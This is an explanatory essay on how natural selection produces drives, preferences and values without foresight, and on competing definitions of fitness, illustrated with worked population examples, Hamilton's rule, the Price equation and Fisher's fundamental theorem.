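# How Evolution Shapes Preferences Without Designing Them, and What Fitness Means for Values

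## How does selection produce purposeful behaviour without foresight?

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable variants differ in how well their bearers survive and reproduce. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace made the idea public in 1858, and biologists still use it to explain why living things suit their environments, such as why fish have fins and cacti store water. It explains much behaviour too. Hares run from foxes, wolves hunt when they are hungry, and people look for food, safety, mates and a longer life. This behaviour looks purposeful, and mostly is. A hare running from a fox is trying to get away, even though the process that gave hares their fear had no goal.

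A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their young and that influences how the young develop. A variant is one of several heritable forms of a gene or trait in a population. Francisco Ayala's *Darwin's Greatest Discovery* (2007) describes pocket mice in Arizona that have sandy fur on pale ground and dark fur on old black lava. Mutations in a single gene account for the difference, and each colour hides the mice from predators that hunt by sight. Variants of behaviour, such as being quicker to take fright, usually involve many genes.

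Drives, preferences and values are different things, though the boundaries between them are not sharp. A drive is an internal state, such as hunger or fear, that pushes an organism towards or away from something. A preference is a disposition to choose one outcome over another, such as ripe fruit over unripe. A value is something an organism or person cares about for its own sake, as a parent might care about a child's flourishing.

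### What selection needs

The usual statement of the conditions for natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, quotes a version from 1985, which in paraphrase runs:

1. Variation: members of a species differ in their bodies, their physiology and their behaviour.
2. Heredity: the differences are partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
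3. Differential reproduction: different variants leave different numbers of offspring, at once or in later generations.

Natural selection can act on behaviour as well as on physical traits. In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin imagined a wolf cub born with a tendency to pursue one kind of prey. He found this plausible because some domestic cats prefer to catch rats and others mice, and people knew that the preference for rats ran in families. If the tendency helped the cub to survive and breed, some of its young would probably inherit it, and repeating this process might produce a new variety of wolf. The process depends on heredity. A wolf that grows strong because of one good summer may raise more cubs than its neighbours, but the cubs do not inherit that strength, so the population does not change.

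Lewontin called his conditions necessary and sufficient, which is slightly too strong. Suppose tall individuals have a few more offspring than short ones, but the offspring of tall parents tend to be a little shorter than their parents. Godfrey-Smith points out that the two effects can cancel, leaving average height unchanged, so the conditions are not sufficient. They are not strictly necessary either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes a population whose variants all have the same average number of offspring, but one variant breeds twice as fast. That population evolves, although the third condition fails if we count only offspring. Godfrey-Smith argues that a summary broad enough to cover noisy, realistic inheritance will not yield definite predictions, while a model with strict assumptions will yield them but fit hardly any real population exactly.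 The strict model is more useful for seeing how the process works.

### A wary variant spreads

In a hypothetical large population of small animals that breed once and then die, some are wary and bolt at a rustle in the grass, and the rest are bold and go on feeding. A wary animal survives to breed with probability 0.50 and a bold one with probability 0.45. Survivors of both kinds have the same number of young, and the young are wary or bold exactly as their parents were.

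If *p* is the wary share of the population in one generation, the share in the next is

*p*′ = *p* × 0.50 / (*p* × 0.50 + (1 − *p*) × 0.45).

The top line counts the wary survivors and the bottom line counts all survivors. The number of young per survivor cancels because it is the same for wary and bold animals. Starting from 1%, the rule gives a wary share of 0.0050/0.4505, or about 1.11%, after one generation. The ratio of wary to bold animals grows by a factor of 0.50/0.45, or about 1.11, each generation. From a starting ratio of 1 to 99, the wary share grows as follows.

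| Generation | Wary share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 25 | 12% |
| 50 | 66% |
| 100 | 99.7% |

An advantage of five percentage points in survival is hard to see in the field. Half of the wary animals die before they breed, and someone who watched a few dozen of each kind might well conclude that wariness made no difference. But this advantage turns a rare variant into a clear majority in 50 generations, which is less than a human lifetime for an animal that breeds yearly.

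By generation 100, almost every animal in the population behaves as if it knew that foxes were dangerous. No animal aimed at this result. Each wary animal ran from a noise, and then either a predator caught it or it lived and bred. None of them compared survival rates or knew that a second variant existed, and nothing outside the animals tracked survival rates either.

A working definition of fitness is the expected contribution of a variant or its bearer to later generations in a given environment, though biologists also use several competing definitions. Here the wary variant is about 1.11 times as fit as the bold one, but that ratio depends on the environment. On an island without predators, the wary animals would lose feeding time without gaining any safety, so the bold variant would be fitter.

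The arithmetic also depends on a large population. In a group of one hundred, a 1% share is a single animal. It has an even chance of dying before it breeds, in which case the variant is lost. Biologists call changes caused by such accidents drift. A fitness advantage makes a variant more likely to spread, but many useful variants must have disappeared early by chance.

### Two causes of one behaviour

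When an animal runs from a rustle, its behaviour has both an immediate cause and an evolutionary one. The immediate cause is a mechanism at work in the animal now, which made it feel afraid when it heard the sound. The evolutionary cause is a history of births and deaths in which fearful animals left more young than fearless ones, and this history explains why the animal has the mechanism. The two explanations are compatible, and neither can replace the other. A full description of the animal's nerves would not explain why animals with such nerves are common, and a full evolutionary history would not show how the nerves make the animal run.

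The two answers are separate, and the animal does not run *in order to* leave descendants. Dog breeding shows the difference. A young pointer will sometimes freeze and point on its first outing, before any training, without knowing that the pose helps a hunter. Breeders' purposes explain why there are pointers, but the dog doesn't share them. No one bred the wary animals, so there isn't even a breeder's purpose behind their behaviour.

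The same division applies to pleasure. *Evolution and Tinkering* (Jacob, 1977) describes how, in birds, the sight of a mate in the right season sets off an almost automatic sequence of courtship, mating and care of the young. Where behaviour became more flexible, the sight of a mate no longer determined what the animal would do, and something else had to bring the sexes together. Jacob thought pleasure did this, and called it "a mere expedient to push individuals to indulge in sex". Discomfort, in his view, keeps animals out of harmful situations. This account is speculative, and he offers no direct evidence about the order of events. But it separates the two kinds of cause. An animal acts because of the pleasure, and it can feel that pleasure because ancestors who could feel it left more young.

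An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce, whether or not it helps now. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Symons (1990) argues that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past. On his view, the human taste for sugar is an adaptation even if it does nothing for anyone's reproduction today. Counting the offspring of living individuals is therefore a poor test of whether a trait is an adaptation. If fever evolved as a defence against infection, the animals with the highest fevers might still have the fewest young, because they were the sickest. The trait must also have spread *because* of what it did. Wariness in the worked example is an adaptation because it became common by saving the animals that had it from predators. If it had become just as common by luck in a tiny population, it would not be an adaptation.

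### Design without a designer

Before Darwin, the standard explanation for traits that fit their purposes well was that someone had designed them. The English clergyman William Paley gave the best-known version in 1802. Paley argued that anyone who finds a watch on a heath infers a watchmaker, because the parts work together to tell the time. The eye is at least as intricate as a telescope, he said, so it too must have had a maker. Darwin read Paley as a student and found the argument convincing. He later agreed that organs have functions, but his theory explained them without a maker.

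Richard Dawkins took the title of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) from Paley's image. He argues that selection is blind, automatic and without purpose, yet not random. New variants arise regardless of what the organism could use, and which of them become common depends on differences like the one between 0.50 and 0.45. Chance alone would almost never assemble an eye, but that is no objection to a process in which chance supplies only the raw variants.

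Godfrey-Smith argues that selection does more than sort what mutation has already made, because it also affects which combinations of mutations are likely to appear. A second mutation might be useful only to wary animals, for example by letting them tell a fox's tread from the wind. While 1% of the population is wary, one such mutation in a hundred occurs in an animal that can use it. Once 66% are wary, about two in three do. Selection has made the combination far more likely by making the first variant common, even though that variant spread only because of what it was already doing. Repeated many thousands of times, this process can produce complicated organs and behaviour.

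Each stage has to be of some use to the animal that has it. Ayala shows that this is possible for eyes by comparing living molluscs. Limpets have a patch of pigmented cells with nerve fibres attached. Slit-shell molluscs have a cup of such cells, which gives some sense of where light is coming from. *Nautilus* has a nearly closed cup with a pinhole, the sea snail *Murex* has a primitive lens, and octopuses have eyes as complex as human ones. The series shows that each of the intermediate eyes is good enough for an animal to live by. It does not record the route that evolution took, because the limpet is not the octopus's ancestor.

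In one sense, then, selection optimises. In the wary and bold population, the average chance of surviving to breed starts at about 0.45, reaches 0.48 by generation 50 and approaches 0.50. Whether it makes sense to say that selection has a goal is a separate question. Darwin wrote of natural selection "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation, but he meant this as a figure of speech. The average stops rising at 0.50, the survival rate of the best variant present. Selection cannot raise it to 0.60 if no animal is ever born with a behaviour that would give that rate.

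Selection can act only on variants that arise, as antibiotic resistance shows. In Ayala's illustration, a mutation that confers resistance to one antibiotic occurs in one bacterium in a million. An infection of billions will therefore contain some cells resistant to any single drug, and those survive and multiply. Resistance to three drugs requires three such mutations in the same cell, a chance of one in a million million million. Triple resistance would be an enormous advantage, but selection cannot spread it because almost certainly no cell has it. This is why doctors treat some infections with several antibiotics together.

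Selection also cannot preserve a variant because it will be useful later. Suppose a variant would save its bearers in a drought 500 generations from now, but until then gives them a survival rate 1% lower than everyone else's. By the time the drought comes, the ratio of its bearers to the rest will have fallen to less than 1/150 of its initial value. Ayala writes that selection does not anticipate future environments, and notes that perhaps more than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct.

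Selection also cannot start again from scratch, which is why Jacob compared it to a tinkerer rather than an engineer. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and tools made for the job, while a tinkerer makes something workable from whatever is available. In the account Jacob takes from the biologist Ernst Mayr, lungs began in fish that lived in stagnant pools, swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet. A larger surface absorbed more oxygen, so selection favoured pouches in the gullet, which became lungs. The vertebrate eye also shows the limits of modifying what already exists. Its light-sensitive cells point away from the light, whereas those of an octopus point towards it. An engineer could turn the vertebrate retina round in the next design, but selection can do so only if a series of small changes leads there, each leaving an eye at least as useful as the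 one before.

Drives evolve in the same piecemeal way. A variant might make a small animal's existing nervous system slightly quicker to startle. The animal then escapes more foxes, but it also bolts from wind and falling branches. The variant spreads as long as these false alarms do less harm than the occasional fox would. The result is a fear of sudden noises, produced without the description of a fox that an engineer might start with.

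## What does "fitness" measure?

Jumpiness helps an animal escape foxes but leaves it less time to feed. Biologists need a single scale for such gains and losses, and they use fitness. The philosopher Elliott Sober explains in *The Two Faces of Fitness* (2001) that the word originally described an organism's vigour, or how well the organism fitted its surroundings. Skill in avoiding predators or building a nest counted towards fitness in this sense. A peacock's tail seemed to be a different kind of trait, because it attracts peahens without helping the bird to survive.

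Biologists later dropped this restriction, because selection acts on mating and fertility as much as on survival. If an animal reaches adulthood with probability *p* and then has *e* offspring on average, its fitness is *p* × *e*. Suppose a plain peacock reaches adulthood with probability 0.6 and then fathers three chicks on average, while a showy one reaches adulthood with probability 0.4 and then fathers six. The plain bird's fitness is 1.8 and the showy bird's is 2.4, so showy tails spread even though showy birds are less likely to reach adulthood. A variant that made an animal sterile would have a fitness of zero, even if it also made the animal almost impossible to kill.

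Some philosophers have tried to keep the older meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* discusses a definition based on Daniel Dennett's work, by which one organism is fitter than another if its traits solve the environment's "design problems" more fully. But nobody can list all these problems. It is also unclear how to weigh staying warm against staying hidden without asking how each affects the number of descendants, and that leads back to counting offspring.

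### Absolute and relative fitness

A variant's absolute fitness is the number of surviving offspring that an individual carrying it is expected to leave over one life cycle. Its relative fitness compares that number with another variant's or with the population average.

The wary and bold animals show why both absolute and relative fitness are useful. Their survival rates are 0.50 and 0.45, so if each survivor leaves 2.1 young, the wary variant has an absolute fitness of 1.05 and the bold variant 0.945. If food becomes scarce and each survivor leaves only 1.6 young, these figures drop to 0.80 and 0.72. The wary variant is still about 1.11 times as fit as the bold one, so its share of the population grows exactly as before, but the population is now dying out. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* recommends absolute fitness for questions about extinction and relative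 fitness for questions about whether a new mutation will take over.

Smith, Doulcier and colleagues point out in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (2026) that either measure can mislead if a model treats it as fixed. A variant with a constant absolute fitness of 1.05 would multiply without limit, but crowding eventually stops the growth of any real population. Models built on relative fitness avoid this by setting the population's size independently of its members' fitness, but then the population never shrinks, however badly its members do.

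### The tautology objection

Herbert Spencer introduced the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and critics have long complained that it is empty. If the fittest organisms are by definition those that leave the most offspring, then saying that the fittest leave the most offspring is trivially true and explains nothing. Karl Popper made a well-known version of this objection. Biologists had invited it by defining fitness as reproductive output, as C. H. Waddington did in 1968.

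The usual reply depends on distinguishing realised fitness from expected fitness. Realised fitness is the number of offspring an organism actually leaves. Expected fitness is the average of the numbers it might leave, weighted by their probabilities. Sober's example is an organism with a 50% chance of leaving no offspring, a 25% chance of leaving one, and a 12.5% chance each of leaving two or three. Its expected fitness is 0.875, even though it can't leave a fraction of an offspring. If it happens to leave three, its realised fitness is three and its expected fitness is still 0.875.

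Michael Scriven described a case in 1959 that illustrates the difference. In the version philosophers usually tell, two identical twins live in the same place. Lightning kills one before it has any young, and the other goes on to breed. Their realised fitness differs because the survivor was luckier, even though both were equally suited to their surroundings.

Susan Mills and John Beatty built a definition on this intuition in 1979, a year after Robert Brandon proposed something similar. On their view, called the propensity interpretation, fitness is a disposition to survive and reproduce, and like any disposition it may not show itself. *Taming fitness* (Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat, 2020) compares it to the fragility of a vase, which is fragile even if it survives a fall. The twins were equally fit in this sense, and the difference in their offspring was drift.

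This removes the circularity. Fitter organisms will probably leave more offspring, but fitness is not defined by the number they actually leave, so a less fit organism may do better in a particular case. Fitness can also be assessed without counting offspring. For example, someone could put dark and sandy mice on black lava, see which ones the owls catch, and predict the colour of next year's mice before any were born.

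The general principle that a tendency to leave more offspring tends to produce more offspring seems rather uninformative. The theory of natural selection gets its content instead from specific claims that could turn out to be false, such as that dark fur hides mice on lava, that young mice inherit dark fur, and that dark mice will therefore become common there.

### Putting a number on a propensity

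The propensity interpretation is harder to defend when its supporters have to specify which number represents the propensity. Mills and Beatty used the expected number of offspring. Doulcier and colleagues object that an average leaves out too much. A fair die has an average score of 3.5, but so does a loaded die that lands only on one or six, equally often. Two organisms with the same expected number of offspring can likewise have quite different chances of leaving very few or very many.

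The difference can affect which variant spreads. Sober imagines two cows that always have two calves each and two others that each toss a coin to decide between one calf and three. Calves take after their mothers. All four cows have an expected two calves, yet the steady type's expected share of the next generation is about 52%. If both gamblers have one calf, the steady type makes up four calves out of six, or 67%. If both have three, it makes up four out of ten, or 40%. The gain in the first case is larger than the loss in the second, so on average the steady type comes out ahead. (Variation between good and bad years also penalises gamblers, by a different calculation.)

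This effect is larger in smaller herds. The geneticist John Gillespie showed that fitness in such cases is roughly the average number of offspring minus σ²/*N*, where σ² is the variance in offspring number and *N* is the population size. The variance for the gambling cows is 1, so their corrected fitness is 1.75 in a herd of four and 1.999 in a herd of a thousand. Sober thinks this counts against the propensity interpretation. The cows could stand in the far corners of a large pasture and never affect one another, yet herd size would still change each type's fitness, so he argues that this number doesn't describe a disposition of the cow. The correction is tiny in large populations, and Sober allows that it may seldom matter for prediction, but he objects to the propensity interpretation as an account of what fitness is.

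Counting one generation ahead can also give the wrong answer. Suppose females outnumber males by two to one in the next generation, and each female has two young. Each male then fathers four on average. A mother of ten daughters can expect 20 grandoffspring, while a mother of five daughters and five sons can expect 30. Both mothers have ten offspring, so the advantage of producing sons shows up only in the number of grandoffspring.

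Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey tried to deal with all of this at once in 2013 by looking infinitely far ahead. They consider every line of descent an organism might have, and define its fitness as

*F* = exp( lim (1/*t*) × E[ln *φ*(*t*)] ), as *t* goes to infinity,

where *φ*(*t*) is the number of descendants at time *t* and E is the average over all the possible lines, weighted by probability. This is, in effect, the long-run factor by which the organism's descendants multiply per unit of time. It takes account of variance and of grandoffspring. But if every possible line eventually dies out, everything has a fitness of zero. Takacs and Bourrat (2021), in *Fitness*, add that a value calculated over infinite time is unlikely to match the differences that drive selection over the next hundred generations, which are the ones biologists can usually study. Doulcier and colleagues have a related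 worry about averaging over environments. It makes sense when conditions come and go, as wet and dry years do, but not when a change is permanent.

In *Fitness and the Twins* (2019), Sober argues that evolutionary theory has no need to call the twins equally fit. If one had been at the top of a mountain and the other at the foot, we might well say that they differed in fitness, because the summit is dangerous in a storm. Twins standing side by side also differ in location, but by less. Sober holds that the theory concerns the fitness of traits. An individual lives only once, so estimating its fitness from that life is like estimating a coin's bias from one toss. A thousand animals with the same trait provide a thousand tosses, and their average helps us estimate the trait's fitness even if the animals differ in other ways.

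The propensity interpretation still has defenders. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, includes the environment, the population and the number of generations in the definition, and argues that it then survives the objections. This seems sensible, although it means an organism has no single fitness value independent of those factors. Lewontin and the philosopher André Ariew had gone further in 2004, arguing that the Darwinian idea of being well suited to an environment is a different concept from the reproductive rates of population genetics, and that no single definition of fitness works in every model. When generations overlap, for instance, the timing of births matters, because a daughter born early adds more to her mother's later share of a growing population than one born late, while the reverse is true in a shrinking population.

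### Different measures for different questions

Recent work mostly supports Ariew and Lewontin on this point. Smith and colleagues recommend starting from rates of birth, death and growth, then deriving the measure that suits the question. Suppose the members of one lineage give birth at a rate of 0.2 a year and die at a rate of 0.1. On average they live ten years and leave two offspring each. The lineage grows at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a year. In a faster-living lineage, both rates are twice as high. Its members also leave two offspring each, but it grows at 0.2 a year. After ten years the slow lineage has multiplied by about 2.7 and the fast one by about 7.4. Although offspring per lifetime is the same in both, selection will favour the fast lineage if a fire has killed most of a population and left room for the survivors to multiply.

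Even a beneficial new mutation can disappear by bad luck, and its growth rate alone does not determine how likely that is. In 1927 J. B. S. Haldane considered a mutation that raises the expected number of offspring from 1 to 1 + *s* in a population of constant size. Under his assumptions about how offspring numbers vary, the mutation escapes early extinction with a probability of about 2*s*, so one with a 1% advantage disappears about 98 times in 100. If offspring numbers vary more than he assumed, the chance of escape is lower, at about 2*s*/σ², where σ² is the variance in offspring number.

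| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Will the population shrink? | Absolute fitness |
| Will a variant's share rise in the next generation? | Relative fitness |
| How fast will a lineage grow when generations overlap? | Growth rate per year |
| Will a new mutation survive its first generations? | Probability of escaping early extinction |

The choice of measure also matters in field studies. *Comparing lifetime and annual fitness measures reveals differences in selection outcomes* (2025) compares measures of fitness in Columbian ground squirrels. The lifetime measures correlated closely with one another but gave somewhat different estimates of how strongly selection acts on the date the squirrels emerge from hibernation in spring. Lifetime measures that adjusted for how well the whole population was doing gave the highest estimates. There was no independent way to tell which estimate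 was most accurate.

Fitness still isn't arbitrary, because once we fix the variants, the environment and the period, how many descendants each variant will probably have depends on facts about the world. The working definition of fitness as expected contribution to later generations is good enough for most purposes here, as long as we can specify which generations and which environment.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

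In the examples so far, each animal affects only its own reproduction. Many animals also help others to reproduce, and the workers in a termite colony may have no young. Under the *p* × *e* formula, a sterile worker has a fitness of zero, so it is puzzling that selection has produced such workers.

William Hamilton solved the puzzle in 1964. A variant that makes its bearer help a relative can spread through the relative's young, because the relative may carry a copy of the same variant. Inclusive fitness takes account of this by adding an organism's effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness, to its own reproduction. Hamilton's rule then gives the condition for help to spread:

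*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring that the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring that the relative has as a result, and *r* is their relatedness. For full siblings *r* is normally one half. This does not mean that siblings have only half of their DNA in common, since any two members of a species have nearly all of it in common. It means that if one sibling inherits a rare variant from a parent, the other has an even chance of inheriting it too.

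Suppose that helping a full sibling leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the sibling with three more. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, and half of three is 1.5, which is more than one, so selection favours the help. Counting copies of the variant gives the same answer. Each of the helper's offspring carries the variant with probability 1/2, so having one fewer loses half a copy on average. Each of the sibling's offspring carries it with probability 1/4, so three more add three quarters of a copy, which is more than the half lost. Selection would not favour the same help to a half-sibling, whose relatedness is 1/4, because a quarter of three is only 0.75. A first cousin, at 1/8, would need to gain more than eight offspring for selection to favour the help.

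The animals can satisfy the rule without knowing any of this. Where nestmates are nearly always siblings, a tendency to feed whoever is in the nest is enough.

Biologists still disagree about how to calculate inclusive fitness. Suppose two siblings would each have four young, but one helps the other, so that the helper has three and its sibling has seven. The helper's inclusive fitness is 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5, which is better than four. The standard definition excludes the three extra young from the sibling's own total because they are already counted in the helper's. Lutz Fromhage and colleagues prefer a "folk" version that includes them, and argue that the standard one fails to predict how organisms behave. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* disputes this, citing the standard version's successful predictions about, for example, how parents divide their resources between sons and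 daughters. Both versions predict that helping will spread in this example.

### When does a value have a fitness?

Hamilton's rule suggests how a value such as concern for a brother or sister could spread, but not every value has a fitness that selection can act on.

Natural selection can change a value only if the value varies from person to person and children tend to inherit the differences. Sober notes that selection can occur without inheritance, but evolution by natural selection requires it. The breeder's equation, *R* = *h*² × *S*, separates selection from inheritance. *S* is the difference between the average for parents, weighted by their number of children, and the average for their whole generation. *h*² is the heritability, roughly the share of the variation that comes from genetic differences which parents pass on. *R* is the resulting change in the next generation's average.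 Suppose we could score people's concern for siblings from 0 to 10, and the weighted average for parents was 0.2 points above the general average. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation would score 0.06 points higher on average. With a heritability of zero, selection would produce no genetic change, however many more children the caring people had.

The value must also change what people do. One person might feed a hungry nephew out of love and another out of duty. If they would act the same way in every situation that affects survival or reproduction, selection cannot favour one motive over the other. In practice the motives would probably lead to different behaviour in some situations, for instance when nobody was watching, but selection could act only on those differences. A value with no effect on behaviour could still become common by drift, or because a gene that influences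 it also does something useful, but that would not make the value itself fit.

A value's fitness also depends on the environment. When food is scarce, giving a meal to a sister might allow her to raise three more children and leave the giver with one fewer. When food is plentiful, the same habit of giving might add only one child to the sister's family and still leave the giver with one fewer. The value is fit when food is scarce and unfit when it is plentiful, though the person who holds it feels the same in both cases.

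Fitness also depends on the surrounding population. Suppose a population contains what game theorists call hawks, which always fight over food, and doves, which back down from hawks and share with each other. Whoever gets the food has two extra offspring, and whoever loses a fight has four fewer. A hawk gains two when it meets a dove, but loses one on average when it meets another hawk. A dove gains nothing when it meets a hawk and one when it meets another dove. If 10% of the population are hawks, the average hawk gains 1.7 and the average dove 0.9. If 90% are hawks, the average hawk loses 0.7 and the average dove gains 0.1. Neither type is fitter in general, and they do equally well when half the population are hawks.

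Takacs and Bourrat describe a similar real case in Gouldian finches, which can have red or black heads. The red-headed birds are more aggressive and do well in a mostly black-headed population, but when they become too common, their success falls because they become worse parents. If caring about never backing down has a fitness among people, it probably depends similarly on their neighbours. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) identifies the assumption that fails in such cases, which is that other individuals' genes make no difference to an individual's fitness. Several standard measures make this assumption by assigning fitness based only on the individual's own traits and the external environment.

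Calling a value fit is therefore a claim about its effects on descendants in a particular setting, not about whether the value is good.

### Genes, teaching and imitation

Children resemble their parents in what they care about, but this does not show that genes are responsible, because children also learn from their parents' teaching and copy what they see at home. One way to separate genetic from learned resemblance is to compare adopted children with both their biological and their adoptive parents. Lewontin's conditions do not require inheritance to be genetic, so a value that spreads by teaching can also undergo a kind of selection.

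When children learn only from their parents, teaching and genetic inheritance have similar effects, because how far a value spreads still depends on how many children its holders raise. A family that teaches its children which berries are poisonous will have more surviving children to teach the next generation. But people also learn from teachers, friends and strangers, so a value can spread without its holders having more children.

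In a hypothetical community of 1,000 adults, 100 are devoted to scholarship and marry one another. If each child counts as half for each parent, the scholars raise 0.8 children per adult and everyone else raises one. The next generation has 80 children of scholars and 900 others. If all the children adopt their parents' values, the scholars' share falls from 10% to about 8%. If the scholars also teach, and 50 children from other families take up their way of life, the next generation has 130 scholars out of 980, or about 13%.

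Devotion to scholarship is doing well if we count learners, since 100 scholars have produced 130, but badly if we count children. If people differ genetically in how readily they take up scholarship, the variants that make them readier will become less common, because scholars have fewer children. Teaching can still spread the value faster than selection makes people resistant to it, particularly because a new idea can reach thousands of people within one generation, which a genetic variant cannot do.

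People who copy the rich or the famous will pick up their values, including ones that had nothing to do with becoming rich or famous. Whether these values also lead to more children depends on whether wealth or fame does so in that society. A claim that evolution favoured some value is therefore incomplete unless we know whether the value spread because its holders had more children or because more people copied them.

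## Does selection maximise fitness, and is fitness its goal?

Biologists who study animal behaviour often assume that natural selection maximises fitness, and predict what an animal will do by asking which action would leave it the most descendants. Most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that any such general principle is true. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch argues that the word "maximise" covers several different claims, and that theory alone supports none of them. The Price equation and Fisher's fundamental theorem are central to the dispute.

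### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that applies to any trait we can score. In the wary and bold population, for instance, a wary animal could score 1 and a bold one 0, so that the average score is the wary share. The equation is

Δ*p̄* = (1/*w̄*) × [Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w* × Δ*p*)],

where

- *p* is an individual's score, *p̄* is the population's average score, and Δ*p̄* is the change in that average from one generation to the next;
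- *w* is the individual's number of offspring, and *w̄* is the average number;
- Cov(*w*, *p*) is the covariance of offspring number and score, which is positive if high scorers tend to have more offspring and negative if they tend to have fewer;
- Δ*p* is the difference between a parent's score and the average score of its offspring, and E is an average over all the parents.

Wary and bold animals breed true, so Δ*p* is zero and only the covariance matters. All survivors have the same number of young, so survival can replace offspring number in the calculation. When 1% of the animals are wary, the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05, or 0.000495. Dividing this by the average survival rate of 0.4505 gives 0.0011, so the wary share rises from 1% to about 1.11%, as in the earlier calculation. In Godfrey-Smith's example, where tall parents have slightly shorter offspring, the positive covariance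 and the negative last term cancel.

The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any population but does not predict which traits will correlate with having more offspring. It also has no term for population size or for how well the population's members live.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

R. A. Fisher had published a related result in 1930. The connection is easiest to see when the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so the first part of the equation becomes the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. The more individuals differ in fitness, the more selection adds to average fitness.

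Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection refines this for organisms with Mendelian genetics. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, gives a version for separate generations:

Δₛ*w̄* = *V*/*w̄*.

Here Δₛ*w̄* is the part of the change in average fitness that comes from changes in gene frequencies, and *V* is the additive genetic variance in fitness. "Additive" means that *V* counts only each gene variant's average effect, whatever it is paired with.

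In one of Grafen's examples, a gene has two variants, A and B. Animals with two copies of A have a fitness of 1.1, those with one copy of each have 1.0, and those with two copies of B have 0.9. Replacing a B with an A therefore always adds 0.1. If the three types make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the population, average fitness is 0.98 and the variance is 0.0056. According to the theorem, average fitness should rise by 0.0056/0.98, or about 0.0057, and it does.

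If AA animals have a fitness of 1.2 instead, the rise given by the theorem differs from the actual rise in average fitness. Replacing a B with an A now adds either 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the other copy. To find *V*, we fit the best straight line through the three fitness values, weighted by how common each type is, and take the variance of the values on the line. The theorem gives a rise of 0.0114. With random mating, average fitness rises by only 0.0074, because mating reshuffles the variants into less favourable pairs. If the organisms fertilise themselves, average fitness rises by 0.0220, although selection contributes the same 0.0114.

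The theorem guarantees only that Δₛ*w̄* cannot be negative, since a variance cannot be negative. Average fitness may still fall overall, and even if it rises, it may not reach the highest possible value. In a population that crowding keeps at a constant size, selection still changes which variants are common, but the average number of surviving offspring per individual cannot rise because crowding cancels the gain.

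### Average fitness can fall

In a hypothetical population, animals meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have three offspring each and two defectors have one each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has five and the cooperator has none. Offspring behave as their parents did.

If *x* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator has 3*x* offspring on average and a defector has 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*. Defectors have more offspring whatever the value of *x*, so they always spread. Starting with one defector in a hundred, the population changes as follows.

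| Generation | Cooperators | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.99 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.87 |
| 8 | 58% | 2.40 |
| 10 | 25% | 1.70 |
| 12 | 3% | 1.09 |

Defectors, the fitter variant, became more common in every generation, while average fitness fell from about 3 to about 1. Selection alone caused the fall. Defectors do well only at the expense of cooperators, and cooperators became rarer as defectors spread.

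Fisher's theorem remains true throughout. When half the animals cooperate, cooperators average 1.5 offspring and defectors 3. Average fitness is 2.25 and the variance is 0.5625, so the theorem gives a rise of 0.25. In the next generation, only a third of the animals are cooperators. If the two types still averaged 1.5 and 3 offspring, average fitness would rise by that amount, to 2.5. But with fewer cooperators to exploit, defectors now average 2.33 offspring and cooperators 1, so average fitness falls to 1.89.

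Price worked out in 1972 that Fisher's theorem concerns only the partial change, here the gain of 0.25. Biologists still disagree about what this quantity means. Birch denies that it is the effect of natural selection, because selection made defectors common and so caused the later loss as well. Grafen defends Fisher's reading. He argues that selection has no foresight, so a measure of it should use the fitness differences that exist now and ignore how they change later. Both would accept the figures in this example. Birch's reading seems better for judging whether selection makes a population fitter, and Grafen's for measuring how strongly selection is acting at a given moment. Grafen also says that claiming selection "improves" fitness in his sense is weaker than claiming it maximises fitness.

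Plants can end up like the defectors. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023) uses an example from a textbook in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. While trees are rare, they gain water and nutrients as the bushes around them die. Once every plant is a tree, the trees shade one another, and each has less energy left for fruit than the original bushes had.

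### Four claims about maximising

Birch separates claims about a population's average fitness from claims about what individual organisms do. He also separates claims about where evolution comes to rest from claims about the direction it moves. Together, these distinctions give four kinds of claim.

| | When the population has settled | While it is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | It is at a maximum | Selection drives it upwards |
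| Individual organisms | Each does the fittest thing open to it | Selection drives the population towards that state |

The defectors are a counterexample to both claims about average fitness, but not to the claims about individuals. Once everyone defects, an animal that cooperated would have no offspring instead of one, so each defector does the best it can given what the others do. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. It is much closer to what students of animal behaviour have in mind, since they want to predict what an animal will do, not how well its population will fare.

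Grafen's Formal Darwinism project tries to give this way of thinking a mathematical basis. He borrows the idea of an optimisation problem from economics, which consists of a set of possible behaviours and a quantity that the best of them maximises. He then proves links between this problem and the Price equation. If organisms differ in how well they solve the problem, every gene's frequency changes in line with its covariance with success. If they all fall equally short of the optimum, selection has no differences to act on, but some possible behaviour would spread if it appeared. If there are no such differences and no possible behaviour would spread, every organism is already behaving optimally.

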